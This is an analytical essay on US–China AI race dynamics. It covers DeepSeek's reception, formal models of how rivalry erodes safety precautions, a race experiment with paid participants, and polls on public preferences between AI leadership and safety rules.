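Because status depends on shared beliefs, one surprising event can change it more than years of gradual progress. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. It was the size of a beach ball and did little but transmit radio signals, yet many Americans took it as proof that their country was falling behind. They also had a military reason to worry, because the rocket was a version of a missile built to carry nuclear warheads between continents. Injured pride and fear of attack would both have caused alarm, so the alarm doesn't show which was stronger.

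In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that performed about as well as its American competitors and seemed to have needed far less computing power. Within days Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the US Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). President Trump called it a "wake-up call" (Brown, *China’s DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua celebrated R1 as having come out of nowhere and put China in front.

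Liu and Widder compared how people discussed DeepSeek in the months after the release. They looked at statements by US officials, Chinese state media, the American discussion site Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. One subject was the chips on which DeepSeek had trained R1. The American company Nvidia had made these less powerful than its best ones so that it could sell them in China despite US export controls. Each group saw them differently:

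| | Officials or state media | Online public |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A chokepoint that leaks | Nvidia's share price |
| China | A blockade that failed | Continued dependence on Nvidia's software |

A committee of the US House of Representatives accused Nvidia of getting around export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. An article on Xinhua's website argued that DeepSeek had destroyed the illusion that the controls could hold China back. Reddit users were more interested in Nvidia's shares, which had lost nearly $600 billion in value on 27 January. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek's success but pointed out that it still relied on Nvidia's software.

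National rivalry was thus more prominent in official language than in the online discussions. But Reddit and Zhihu users are not typical of either country, and people who write about share prices may still care about national rank. Public statements are also weak evidence of leaders' motives. An official who wants stricter export controls has good reason to call a Chinese model a threat, whether their underlying concern is status, security or something else.

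The official reactions could reinforce each other. American officials treated R1 as evidence that the controls needed strengthening, while Xinhua's website described the controls as an attempt to strangle Chinese industry and a reason for Chinese firms to innovate on their own. Tighter controls would give China more reason to believe it is under attack, and Chinese firms' success without American technology would give the United States more reason to worry. This cycle could occur in a perceptual dilemma, but also between two governments that understand each other perfectly and both want to be first.

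Liu and Widder describe a related feedback loop inside each country, in which officials use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, and people later cite these measures as proof that there is a race. After R1 was released, American officials argued for building data centres faster, even though the model's efficiency might have weakened the case for building so many.

Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* contrasts the clear milestones of the space race, such as reaching orbit and landing on the Moon, with the continuous development of AI. When American astronauts walked on the Moon in 1969, the world could see that the United States had got there first. An AI company leads only until a competitor releases something better, so a leader may never be able to declare victory and relax. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, people in Washington and Silicon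 Valley again asked who was winning.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for space while each was still trying to reach the Moon first. Both signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before the Moon landing.

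## How rivalry and fear of falling behind reduce safety in a race

Wanting to be first becomes dangerous when competitors can go faster by being less careful. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that the atomic bomb he was helping to build might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until they had tested the bomb. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) attributes the project's haste partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. The paper also cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war, so fear of a German bomb doesn't fully explain them.

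### Skill, caution and the order of finish

The best-known model of this problem comes from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams, which could be companies or countries, competing to build the first very powerful AI. (A journal published the paper in 2016.)

Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, which is how fast it could go without any precautions, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, since no other team's AI comes into use.

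| Outcome | Value to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and the AI is safe | 1 |
| A rival wins and the AI is safe | 1 − *e* |
| Disaster, whoever wins | 0 |

Here *e* is enmity, which measures how bad a rival's safe victory is for a team. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

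### How careful the leader can afford to be

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one is behind by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the team behind can win only with a safety level below *s* − *d*, because it has to make up for its lower capability by taking more risk.

If the laggard does this, it wins and can expect a value of almost *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). It will therefore undercut the leader when

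*s* − *d* > *s* × (1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The highest safety level the leader can choose without losing its place is *s* = *d*/*e*, or full safety if *d*/*e* is 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and Emery-Xu and colleagues derive it as a special case of their model.

Suppose the gap is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5, and the leader tries a safety level of 0.6. The laggard expects 0.3 if it stays behind and nearly 0.4 if it cuts its own safety to just below 0.4, so it cuts. The leader then cuts its safety slightly to get back in front, and the two keep undercutting each other until the leader reaches 0.4. To win at that point, the laggard would have to go below 0.2, which would give it slightly less than the 0.2 it expects from staying behind. The leader therefore wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

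The next table shows the result for three levels of enmity, always with a gap of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader expects | Laggard expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |

At an enmity of 0.5, both teams would do better if they could commit to full safety. The leader would then expect a payoff of 1 and the laggard 0.5. Rendall and colleagues think that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. With this gap, the model produces such a risk once enmity passes about 0.22, so it doesn't require extreme enmity.

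Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the laggard's. The leader cuts corners on safety because it expects the laggard to undercut it, regardless of how the leader feels about losing. If the United States is ahead of China, how safely it develops AI depends on how bad it thinks an American victory would be for China.

The leader may be wrong about the laggard's enmity. If that enmity is 0.2 but the leader thinks it is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60 per cent chance of disaster, although it could have been completely safe and still won. This is a version of Plous's perceptual dilemma.

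### Why it can be dangerous to know who is ahead

The size of the gap matters as much as enmity. If enmity is 0.5 and the laggard halves the gap to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 per cent. In an exact tie, any enmity at all reduces safety to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, or not even that. The following figures apply their results to two teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 2:

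| What each team knows | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 | At enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 19% | 33% |
| Both teams' | 23% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so in this example it doesn't bother. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team wins only if its competitor is weak too. When everyone knows everything, even two very capable teams will take big risks if they happen to be close. (More information isn't always worse. At low enmity, and when capability counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own.)

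People who present AI as a race keep reporting who is ahead and by how much. In the model, news that the lead is shrinking makes both sides less careful, even if the news is accurate and their enmity toward each other hasn't changed.

### Three motives behind one number

Enmity in the model requires only that a team prefer its own victory, not that it hate its rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. When the market is large enough, firms that don't dislike each other still race, even though each can expect to lose by reaching AGI.

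Zero-sum beliefs, positional preferences and fear of a rival can each raise enmity. Suppose country A is 0.2 behind country B. If B builds a safe AI first, A will get 0.8 of what it would have gained by winning, for example through new medicines and cheaper goods. An official in A who cares only about A's own result has an enmity of 0.2, so B can be completely safe and still win.

An official who holds a zero-sum belief thinks that A will lose much of what B gains, so she expects A to get 0.5 instead of 0.8. Her enmity is 0.5.

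Another official accepts the 0.8 but has a positional preference. He values results as *a* − *g* × *b*, where *g*, his degree of positionality, is 0.5. A's victory is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 to him, and B's is worth 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. The rival's victory is worth half as much to him as his own country's, so his enmity is also 0.5.

A third official has an instrumental concern for position. She doesn't mind coming second in itself, but she sees a 50% chance that B will use its lead to do 0.6 of damage to A. Her expected payoff from B's victory is therefore 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, and her enmity is also 0.5.

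With any of these three officials in charge of country A, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent instead of zero. Someone who saw only how much risk the two countries took could not tell which official was in charge.

Each motive needs a different remedy, as with the three reasons for refusing the agreement between A and B. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. Trust would do little for the official who simply wants to be first. Sharing technology could backfire with the official who fears B, if it gave B more means to do harm. A joint project might satisfy all three officials, since neither country would come first, but only if each country trusted the other not to continue its own project in secret.

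Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, analyse another remedy, which changes the prize. Under a windfall clause, AI companies promise in advance to give away much of any extremely large profits. Suppose two companies have an enmity of 0.5, each pledges half of such profits, and both value the good causes as highly as their own profits. The loser now gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from the half the rival keeps and 0.5 from the donated half, or 0.75 altogether. Enmity falls to 0.25, and with a gap of 0.2 the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 20 per cent.

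This works because Bova and colleagues assume that the winner can divide the prize. Countries could share profits or medicines, but not first place. A pledge to donate money would also do little to reassure a government that fears the winner's weapons.

Later models also combine several motives into one number, though some of the researchers discuss them separately. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that enmity may be high because the competitors are already rivals or because losing could greatly harm a country's security. The United States, for example, would presumably have taken fewer risks in building an atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain. Even bitter enemies have little reason to develop a slightly better fighter jet recklessly, because such a jet doesn't threaten a country's survival. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention prestige only in a note, as a further benefit of winning.

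*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a model that assumes countries value relative capability over absolute safety. In the model, a country that pauses to improve safety loses security if its opponent continues, so both countries reduce their work on alignment (making AI do what people intend) to the minimum. This result follows from the assumed preferences, so it is not evidence that governments have them.

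### Luck and secrecy

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage. That is why a tie is so dangerous. Real research involves luck, which Emery-Xu and colleagues add to the model. If a team's score is higher than its rival's by *x*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *x*)).

They call *m* the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, luck alone decides the winner. With an advantage of 0.2, a team wins 73 per cent of the time if *m* is 5 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach the formula *d*/*e*.

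A less decisive race is usually safer, because cutting corners does less to improve a competitor's chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew whether extra effort would help, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results in journals. Once the Americans and British became confident that a bomb was possible, they spent far more on speed, and less on safety relative to speed. Confident predictions that powerful AI is imminent could have a similar effect, even if mistaken.

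Luck also changes the effect of information. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* was above 6, and less dangerous when it was below 6. If nobody can be sure of winning, openness helps mainly because a competitor that is hopelessly behind learns this and stops taking risks.

Secrecy, by contrast, can leave a leader convinced that it is behind. In 1957 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet government hoped that the Americans would give up. The Americans couldn't check the claim, believed it and built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961, when they discovered their mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Fear of falling behind had driven a country that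 was ahead. (The researchers chose this and their other historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.)

In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. A variant that is probably closer to AI includes the risk from the team that comes second, which may also run dangerous tests. When the safety of both teams matters, each gets less of the benefit of its own caution and so takes less care. If the race is also decisive, it can become extremely dangerous at quite low levels of enmity.

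### Laggards that would rather gamble

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), countries decide repeatedly whether to use a technology now or wait until they understand it better, and a country that is behind can catch up while it waits.

If enmity is moderate, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. A close race is then more dangerous, as in the original model. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it would rather gamble on the risky technology than wait and probably lose. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard no longer needs to gamble to have a good chance of winning.

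If this is right, keeping a rival slightly behind may be the worst policy when enmity is high. A leader would be safer if its rival were either level with it or far enough behind to give up. The models therefore have conflicting implications for whether to widen or narrow a gap, but more enmity never makes a race safer in any of them.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the danger. For example, a government might use an AI weapon only if the chance of disaster is below 10 per cent. At 12 per cent, it does not use the weapon. If researchers reduce the risk to 8 per cent, the government starts using it, and the actual danger rises from zero to 8 per cent. Further improvements would reduce the danger again.

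### When disaster is much worse than defeat

Enmity measures a rival's victory against a disaster, so it also depends on how bad people think the disaster would be. Suppose A values its own safe victory at 1, B's safe victory at 0 and a disaster at −*C*. Rescaling these values to match the original model, where disaster is 0 and A's victory is 1, gives an enmity of 1/(1 + *C*).

If a disaster is no worse than defeat, *C* is 0 and enmity is 1. If a disaster is as far below defeat as victory is above it, *C* is 1 and enmity is 0.5. When *C* reaches 4, enmity falls to 0.2, which is low enough for full safety with a gap of 0.2. Enmity falls because A has concluded that losing control of AI would be far worse than losing the race, not because A likes or trusts B more.

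A similar idea is central to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two countries that can either race to build superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Depending on how bad a catastrophe would be, how far apart the countries are, and how much the winner gains over the loser, they end up in one of four situations:

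| Situation | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, because racing isn't worth the risk to either |
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears losing more than catastrophe |
| Trust | Both would rather pause, but each will do so only if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it |

Preemption is most likely when the countries are nearly level. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain. The size of that advantage reflects hostility, how much the loser benefits and how quickly victory brings military power, so here too a single number combines several motives.

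Roussel and colleagues conclude that pausing can be in a country's own interest, though they think the conditions for it are still limited. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, but the model's logic doesn't depend on who built it. The model can't show how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that concern is rising, but these are weak evidence of what the people who would have to order a pause believe.

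### A race between paid volunteers

All these models assume that competitors calculate well and act on the result. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on a small online race run to see how people behave. About 340 people completed it, 44 per cent of them from South Africa and 11 per cent from Poland.

The researchers put participants in pairs and asked each to represent a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points:

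| | Opponent plays Safe | Opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After five rounds, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a 60 per cent maximum, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

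Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and a person's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. They added the 10 per cent version after seeing that people hadn't behaved as they expected.

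The last two columns below show what each player could expect to earn on average if both always made the same move.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe moves | Points if both always play Safe | Points if both always play Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

People chose Unsafe more than half the time, even when doing so throughout would have cost a pair nearly all its expected earnings. They chose it somewhat more often when the risk was 10 per cent than when it was higher. But the researchers ran the three versions one after another over about a year, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of participants in the 10 per cent version and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version. After accounting for nationality, the course of the race and other differences, the researchers found no clear effect of the risk level.

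### Following the opponent and falling behind

When their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han did an exploratory search for other patterns in 2,888 decisions made after the first round. A new experiment would need to confirm any patterns found this way, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their opponents' last move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had just done so, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. Players whose first move was Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe later.

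The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that ignored first moves. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates were in the opposite direction. Averaged over all situations, people who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe. That could be because habitual risk-takers get ahead by taking risks, which would hide a real effect of falling behind.

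Both patterns narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis that had been preregistered, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless overall than others. Part of the apparent imitation may therefore come from two risk-takers happening to be paired together.

The experiment also can't show that competition makes people reckless, because every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the risk. The policies they recommend to reduce competitive pressure may be sensible, but testing them would have required some players to develop the technology alone, or without a prize for finishing ahead.

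The experiment also can't separate a wish to be first from a wish for money. The £2 prize was as large as the fixed payment for taking part, so a player who fell behind was losing money as well as rank. Only winners could suffer a setback, so someone who stayed behind risked nothing by playing Unsafe. A player with no interest in rank therefore had good reason to behave as the paper's title describes.

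One situation in the game could have revealed a positional preference. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the opponent always plays Unsafe. A player who does the same will tie and can expect about 7 points. A player who chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe afterwards will finish half a step behind, avoid any setback and keep nearly 17 points. Someone who understood this and still chose to tie would be giving up money to avoid coming second. The researchers didn't design the experiment to look for such people, and confusion about the rules could produce the same behaviour.

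The setback also hit only the winner, whereas a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model hits everyone. Concern about harming others therefore gave players no reason to hold back. The results may apply better to a company risking its own money than to a government risking a disaster for everyone.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, later ran the same game with seven language models as players. They told some of the models to act as an executive who believes that rival firms can do well only at each other's expense. In races with three to five players, the link between a player's position and Unsafe play varied with both the model and the character it was given. Some models could state the rules but not keep track of the score. Simulations of this kind are poor evidence of how people with zero-sum beliefs would behave.

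A better test would use human players and measure beforehand their zero-sum beliefs and how much they care about their position relative to others. Researchers could pay some pairs the same amount whoever finished first, and show only some pairs who was ahead. If people in the equal-pay races still took more risks after learning they were behind, money could not be the reason.

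## What surveys and message experiments find about leading in AI and safety

Since at least 2018, researchers have asked Americans how their country compares with China in AI and how much it matters to be ahead. The answers depend a good deal on how the questions are worded. Far fewer researchers have tested whether describing AI as a race changes people's views.

### How many Americans want to lead

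In spring 2025 RAND, a research institute, asked 2,000 adults from a nationally representative panel how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI. The scale ran from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Seventy-two per cent chose 6 or higher, including 37 per cent who chose 10, and 15 per cent chose 4 or lower. RAND funded the survey from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

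Pew Research Center put a similar question to 3,488 adults in June 2026. It found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, and another 34 per cent thought it "somewhat" important. The combined 77 per cent is slightly more than RAND's figure. The 43 per cent alone is much lower, but Pew's answer options were words rather than numbers, so the gap may not reflect a fall in support.

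In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall describe a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay competitive in AI. In the survey, 79 per cent of adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

| Source | What respondents rated | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
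| RAND | Being the world leader in AI development and use | 72% (6 or more out of 10) |
| Pew Research Center | Being the world's leader in developing AI | 77% (at least somewhat important) |
| Vigers and Lall | Having more advanced AI than other countries | 79% (important) |

About three-quarters of Americans think leading in AI matters at least somewhat. Roughly four in ten care a great deal, judging by RAND's top score and Pew's top two answers.

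None of these questions asked people to give anything up, so even Gallup's explicit comparison with other countries can't distinguish a positional preference from a zero-sum belief or fear of a rival.

In Pew's survey, 56 per cent of people aged 65 and over rated leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26 per cent of those under 30. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give it that rating (54 per cent against 34), as were men than women (50 against 36) and graduates than non-graduates (50 against 39). Chinoy and colleagues, however, found that zero-sum beliefs were stronger among younger Americans and slightly stronger among Democrats. If a general zero-sum outlook were the main reason for wanting to lead in AI, younger people should be the keenest, so these results suggest that it isn't.

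A narrower belief, that trade helps other countries and hurts America, fits better. Mutz and Kim found that it was more common among older and better-educated people. The wish to lead in AI is also more common in these groups. But comparisons between whole groups are weak evidence, and Republicans may simply be following a Republican president who talks about winning.

### What familiarity with AI tells us

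RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI. The results were almost identical to those on American leadership, with 72 per cent answering 6 or more and 38 per cent answering 10. People who said they were more familiar with applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND accounted for sex, education and age, but they were not clearly more worried about China leading.

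RAND concludes that many Americans want to lead in AI because they see opportunities in the technology, while their worries about China reflect rivalry in general. The claim about rivalry is plausible. If people who know little about AI worry just as much about China leading in it, they might give the same answer about shipbuilding or quantum computers. A survey could easily test this by asking them about another technology.

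The first half is more doubtful. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may conclude that AI will be powerful. That is a reason to want their country to lead whether they care about income, pride or defence, so familiarity could strengthen any of the motives. RAND's chart also shows concern about China rising slightly with familiarity, and the difference between a clear link and an unclear one may be due to chance.

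The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that adults who knew more about current AI were more likely to support stronger regulation. The institute is a campaign group with an obvious interest in that result, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found the same link in an academic survey of seven countries. These findings are compatible with RAND's, since people who take AI seriously may want their country to lead in it and also want the government to control it.

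### Who people think is ahead

A promise to "stay ahead" implies that the country is ahead, but many Americans don't think it is. In Pew Research Center's survey, 12 per cent said the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, 36 per cent said China was, 18 per cent called the two about equal, and 33 per cent weren't sure.

A poll of Americans published the same month by Public First, a British research firm, got a very different result. According to Futurism, 51 per cent thought the United States was leading, 24 per cent thought China was and 25 per cent didn't know. Pew also offered a tie as an option, but that doesn't explain the difference, because among respondents who named one of the two countries, 25 per cent chose the United States in Pew's survey and 68 per cent did in Public First's.

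The samples and the exact questions differed, but a gap of that size suggests many people have no settled view. A politician could probably persuade them either that America is safely ahead or that it is losing. This matters because Davidai and Tepper found Americans were less inclined to see relations with China as zero-sum after being reassured of their country's advantage.

Public First questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, though not in China. In 11 of the countries, more people thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was, though not necessarily a majority. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports that at least 40 per cent of people in Canada, Britain and France put China in front, and that people trusted Chinese models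 less.

In the same poll, just over a third of people included the development of AI among their main concerns for the next five years, more than included immigration, energy security or geopolitical rivalries (GZERO Media, 2026). Worry about the technology is therefore at least as widespread as worry about rival powers, though someone who fears that China will win the AI race could reasonably have chosen either AI or geopolitical rivalries.

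### When safety and the lead conflict

In the Gallup survey, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Another 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules, and 11 per cent were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among both Republicans and independents.

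Seventy-nine per cent also thought it important to have more advanced AI than other countries. If the same people answered both questions, at least 59 per cent of Americans (80 + 79 − 100) wanted both the lead and the rules.

People who want AI developed more slowly may still not want to fall behind China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a poll that made this conflict explicit. Change Research, the polling company where Swartz works, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if these might cede the lead in AI to China. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it.

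In March 2025 the company had asked 2,299 registered voters a similar question about American companies becoming less competitive, and most chose stricter rules then too. A majority in that survey also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development. Someone who cared only about how good American AI was would have no reason to slow China down, so these voters must have minded China's progress itself, whether from fear, rivalry or a belief that it came at America's expense.

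Swartz concludes that voters care about both leading in AI and safety, but that most choose safety when they have to pick one. The polls support a weaker claim, because they present losing the lead only as a possibility. Suppose a voter values the lead at 10 and stricter rules at 3, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that America would lose the lead because of the rules. She expects to gain 3 and lose 2, so she picks the rules. Her answer is counted as putting safety first, although she values the lead more than three times as much as the rules. If a speaker convinced her that the chance was above 30 per cent, she would oppose the rules, even though her priorities had not changed.

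Americans are also more willing to work with allies and friendly countries than with other countries in general. When Gallup asked how the country should develop AI, 42 per cent favoured working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 per cent with a smaller group of close allies, and 14 per cent alone. But in a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, 51 per cent wanted to coordinate AI regulation with "other countries" and 49 per cent wanted to act independently (Fox News, 2026). Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. Neither result shows how voters would feel about an agreement with China.

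### Sponsors and wording

Organisations often pay for polls to support an argument. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stronger oversight of AI, gave TIME a poll in which large majorities of both parties were sceptical of racing China without domestic regulation. In March 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative workers who see AI as a threat to their jobs, reported that rules for AI and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that America must lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*).

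Such polls are easy to tilt through the choice of options. If the only alternative to caution is racing with no rules, people who want both a lead and rules have to choose caution. A sponsor with the opposite aim could ask whether America should lead the world in AI or let China do so, and the same people would have to choose an American lead. Both sponsors could then accurately report that a majority had chosen the option they favored.

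Polling by safety groups does not fully explain the popularity of safety rules. In Gallup's poll, 80 per cent of respondents favoured keeping the rules. Gallup's partner exists to promote American competitiveness, so this result is more convincing than the same figure from a safety group would be.

In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, support for the same ban on local data centres depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was data centres with no rules specific to AI, 57 per cent preferred the ban, but only 38 per cent did when the alternative was data centres with safety rules and other protections. Across eight questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent.

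Two of those questions bear on whether talk of national security makes safety measures more popular:

| Measure | Democrats | Republicans | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% | 71% |
| Federal national-security testing of the most capable models | 56% | 65% | 59% |

Republicans liked the national-security version more than Democrats did but liked plain safety testing even more, so the security wording doesn't seem to have increased their support. The comparison is only suggestive because the two questions differed in other ways and the institute didn't put them to separate, randomly assigned groups.

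A survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has warned against barring states from regulating AI, came closer to comparing the two frames. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the results from nearly 6,200 Americans, many of them in six states with important elections or strong AI laws. Voters read quotations from well-known people without being told who had said them.

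One statement came from David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, who wanted to "help our companies win" by removing red tape and building more AI infrastructure in America. Thirty-five per cent agreed and 21 per cent disagreed. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's appeal to developers to build systems that reflect justice and reverence for life, 38 per cent with Sam Altman's promise that AI would speed up science, and 32 per cent with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation.

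Far more people agreed with the Pope's quotation than with Sacks's, but the two differ in much more than their framing. Sacks asks people to accept fewer regulations and more construction, while the Pope asks only for others to think harder about ethics. It would have been fairer to compare the Pope's quotation with an equally uncontroversial statement about American leadership. Most people who agreed with a quotation probably held that view already, so their agreement doesn't show that it persuaded them.

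### Public preferences outside the United States

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. They asked people to choose between imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed for either safety or innovation and put either government or industry in charge of regulation, at either the national or international level. The researchers combined these features at random in what is called a conjoint experiment, which let them estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

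People chose proposals aimed at safety over those aimed at innovation by a margin of 12 percentage points, which works out at about 56 per cent to 44 in a straight choice between two proposals. The other two features of the proposals had about a quarter as much effect. The preference for safety was similar for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war.

Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI, along with the British and Americans. They also leaned towards safety over innovation, but chance could explain the small margin (*p* = 0.072). They preferred government regulation to self-regulation by companies, and national regulation to international. Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, while people in the other five countries favoured international rules.

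Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that support for international rules is lower in the two AI powers because of their competitive position. That is reasonable, since a leading country has the most to lose from common limits. But Chinese respondents may also trust their own government more than foreign ones, and Americans are often wary of international bodies even on subjects that don't involve a race. The proposals didn't mention rivals, so respondents who favoured "innovation" could have wanted better medicines or a higher national rank.

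Across all seven countries combined, people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs preferred safety less strongly than others did. Officials tend to come from this group, which is one reason polls of the whole public may not reflect what governments want.

A preference for safety in regulation doesn't necessarily extend to weapons. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents in every country rated the defence system least appropriate.

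The researchers expected people who saw AI as risky to be less favourable to its military use. They found the opposite, after accounting for other attitudes:

| One point higher on a seven-point scale of | Difference in support for military AI |
|---|---|
| Seeing benefits in AI | +0.45 |
| Accepting the use of military force | +0.17 |
| Seeing risks in AI | +0.10 |
| Objecting in principle to lethal autonomous weapons | −0.01 |

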